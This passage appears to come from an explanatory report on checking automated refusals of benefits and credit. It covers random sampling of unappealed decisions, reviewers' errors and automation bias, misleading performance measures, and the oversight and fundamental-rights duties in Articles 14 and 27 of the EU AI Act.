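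1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95/400) = 0.021,

or about 2 percentage points either way. The true rate is therefore probably between 3% and 7%. If the group had 10,000 unappealed refusals, around 500 people have been wrongly refused without complaining, and the number is probably between 300 and 700.

If a second group has 36 errors in 400 cases, its rate is 9%. The gap between the groups is 4 points, with a margin of about 3.5, so the second group probably gets worse decisions. A sample of 50 cases is too small to show this, because at an error rate near 5% the margin is 6 points, larger than the rate itself.

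The agency also has to decide who gets the benefit of the doubt. If it has promised to stop the system when more than 8% of refusals are wrong, it could stop only when the whole margin of error lies above 8%, which takes at least 45 errors in 400 cases. Or it could stop when any part of the margin lies above 8%, which takes only 23. The stricter rule makes the agency prove that its system is good enough, which seems right for payments that people live on.

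A limit is useful only if someone can enforce it. Australia launched Robodebt despite the errors its own pilot had revealed. An outside body, such as an auditor or ombudsman, should therefore hold the results and have the power to suspend the system.

#### Mistakes by the people who check

The people who decide cases afresh also make mistakes. If they wrongly disagree with 3% of correct decisions, a perfect system would appear to have made 12 errors in 400 cases. Two people should decide each case separately, with a third to settle disagreements.

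Reviewers may also repeat an error already in the file. If the software used the wrong income and the file shows the same figure, anyone who relies on the file will agree with the refusal. In at least some cases, the agency needs to check the facts with an employer or the claimant. Hearing from the agency may alarm the claimant, so the agency should promise that the check can't leave her worse off.

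Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the correct result of a decision is often difficult or impossible to identify. Benefit rules usually settle whether someone qualifies, but nobody knows whether a refused borrower would have repaid. A lender could find out how many of the people its software refuses would repay by making small loans to a random sample of them, though it would lose money on some of the loans.

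Comparing groups may require sensitive information such as ethnicity or religion. The European Union changed its AI Act in July 2026 to let deployers use such data to detect bias when strictly necessary, with safeguards that include deleting the data afterwards. The change doesn't require deployers to look for bias.

#### What the check does for reviewers

Sampling would also make wrongful refusals a little riskier for the officer who thought a claim was probably good. Checking 400 of 10,000 unappealed refusals, or 4%, would raise her risk of blame for refusing from 3.5% to about 6%, still well below the 15% risk of approving. Sampling won't correct her incentives unless her supervisors also change how they judge her. They could assess reviewers on wrongful refusals as well as wrongful payments, scaling up the number of wrongful refusals found to allow for the many refusals that nobody checks.

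### Measures that make a bad system look good

Agencies and companies often judge a system by figures that are easy to collect. Several of these can improve when the people affected are grateful, afraid or resigned:

| Common measure | How a bad system can score well | What to record instead |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | People go along with wrong decisions because objecting is risky or seems useless | Error rate among unappealed decisions, by group |
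| Satisfaction | People can like advice that doesn't help them | Money or services wrongly withheld, and for how long |
| Number of complaints | Those who depend most on the deployer may complain least | Share of all errors that came to light through a complaint |
| Reviewers' agreement with the software | A reviewer who approves everything always agrees | Share of the software's errors that reviewers catch, and of its right outputs that they wrongly override |

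The Nigerian health workers, for example, were satisfied with feedback that did little or nothing to improve their care plans. Satisfaction and acceptance are still worth recording because they help predict whether people will use a service, but they can't show whether its decisions are correct.

Combining appeals with the random sample gives a better picture of errors than either alone. Suppose that appeals corrected 100 errors in the first group and, judging from the sample, another 500 went unreported. Appeals then caught 100 of 600 errors, or about 17%. In the second group, appeals corrected 20 errors and an estimated 900 went unreported, so appeals caught about 2%. By this estimate, the second group had about 50% more errors than the first, even though it had only a fifth as many successful appeals.

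Measuring how well reviewers catch errors takes more effort, because an ordinary file doesn't show whether the software was wrong. The agency can add a few invented cases with known errors to each reviewer's normal work. A reviewer who catches 4 of 20 such errors is mostly approving whatever she is given, even if records show she opened every file. If most of her colleagues do the same, the cause is probably the workload or the way the software presents its results, and disciplining her would achieve little.

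### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act covers both human oversight and the assessment of a system before its first use, but the main duties don't apply yet. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must enable reviewers to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias.

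Awareness is a weak requirement. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that providers may treat it as a duty to display a notice, and argue that courts and regulators should expect measures that reduce over-reliance. A notice doesn't give a reviewer more time. The duty also falls on the provider, while the deployer controls the reviewer's workload, training and working conditions. Under the Act, deployers must choose competent people for oversight, but they don't have the same duty concerning automation bias.

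Automation bias is the only psychological bias that the EU AI Act names. Laux and Ruschemeier think this could encourage providers to make reviewers so suspicious that they overrule correct outputs. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study already ignored much of the advice that would have earned them more. Excessive deference is also hard to prove, because a single wrong approval could have many causes. A record of many decisions, including the reviewer's first opinion in each case, would be much better evidence.

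For remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum. People seeking asylum are probably among those most afraid to complain, so the exception could remove a check where errors are least likely to be corrected on appeal.

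The European Commission's *Article 27* requires some deployers of high-risk AI systems to assess, before first use, how the system could affect people's fundamental rights. The duty applies to public bodies and private companies that provide public services, for most kinds of high-risk system, and to deployers that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They must identify which groups the system is likely to affect and how it could harm them, describe their human oversight, and say what they will do if harm occurs, including how they will handle complaints. They then send the results to the authority that supervises the market.

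A lender like the stallholder's would have to do this in the EU, but an ordinary private employer that screens job applicants would not. The article requires deployers to update the assessment when circumstances change, but not to count errors among people who never complained. A deployer could therefore describe a good complaints process without learning that nobody uses it.

The July amendments postponed both articles from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring, credit and public benefits. For AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, Article 14 applies from 2 August 2028.

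A system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. The exemption also covers new copies of the same model. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but a private lender could keep using unchanged software without ever coming under either article.
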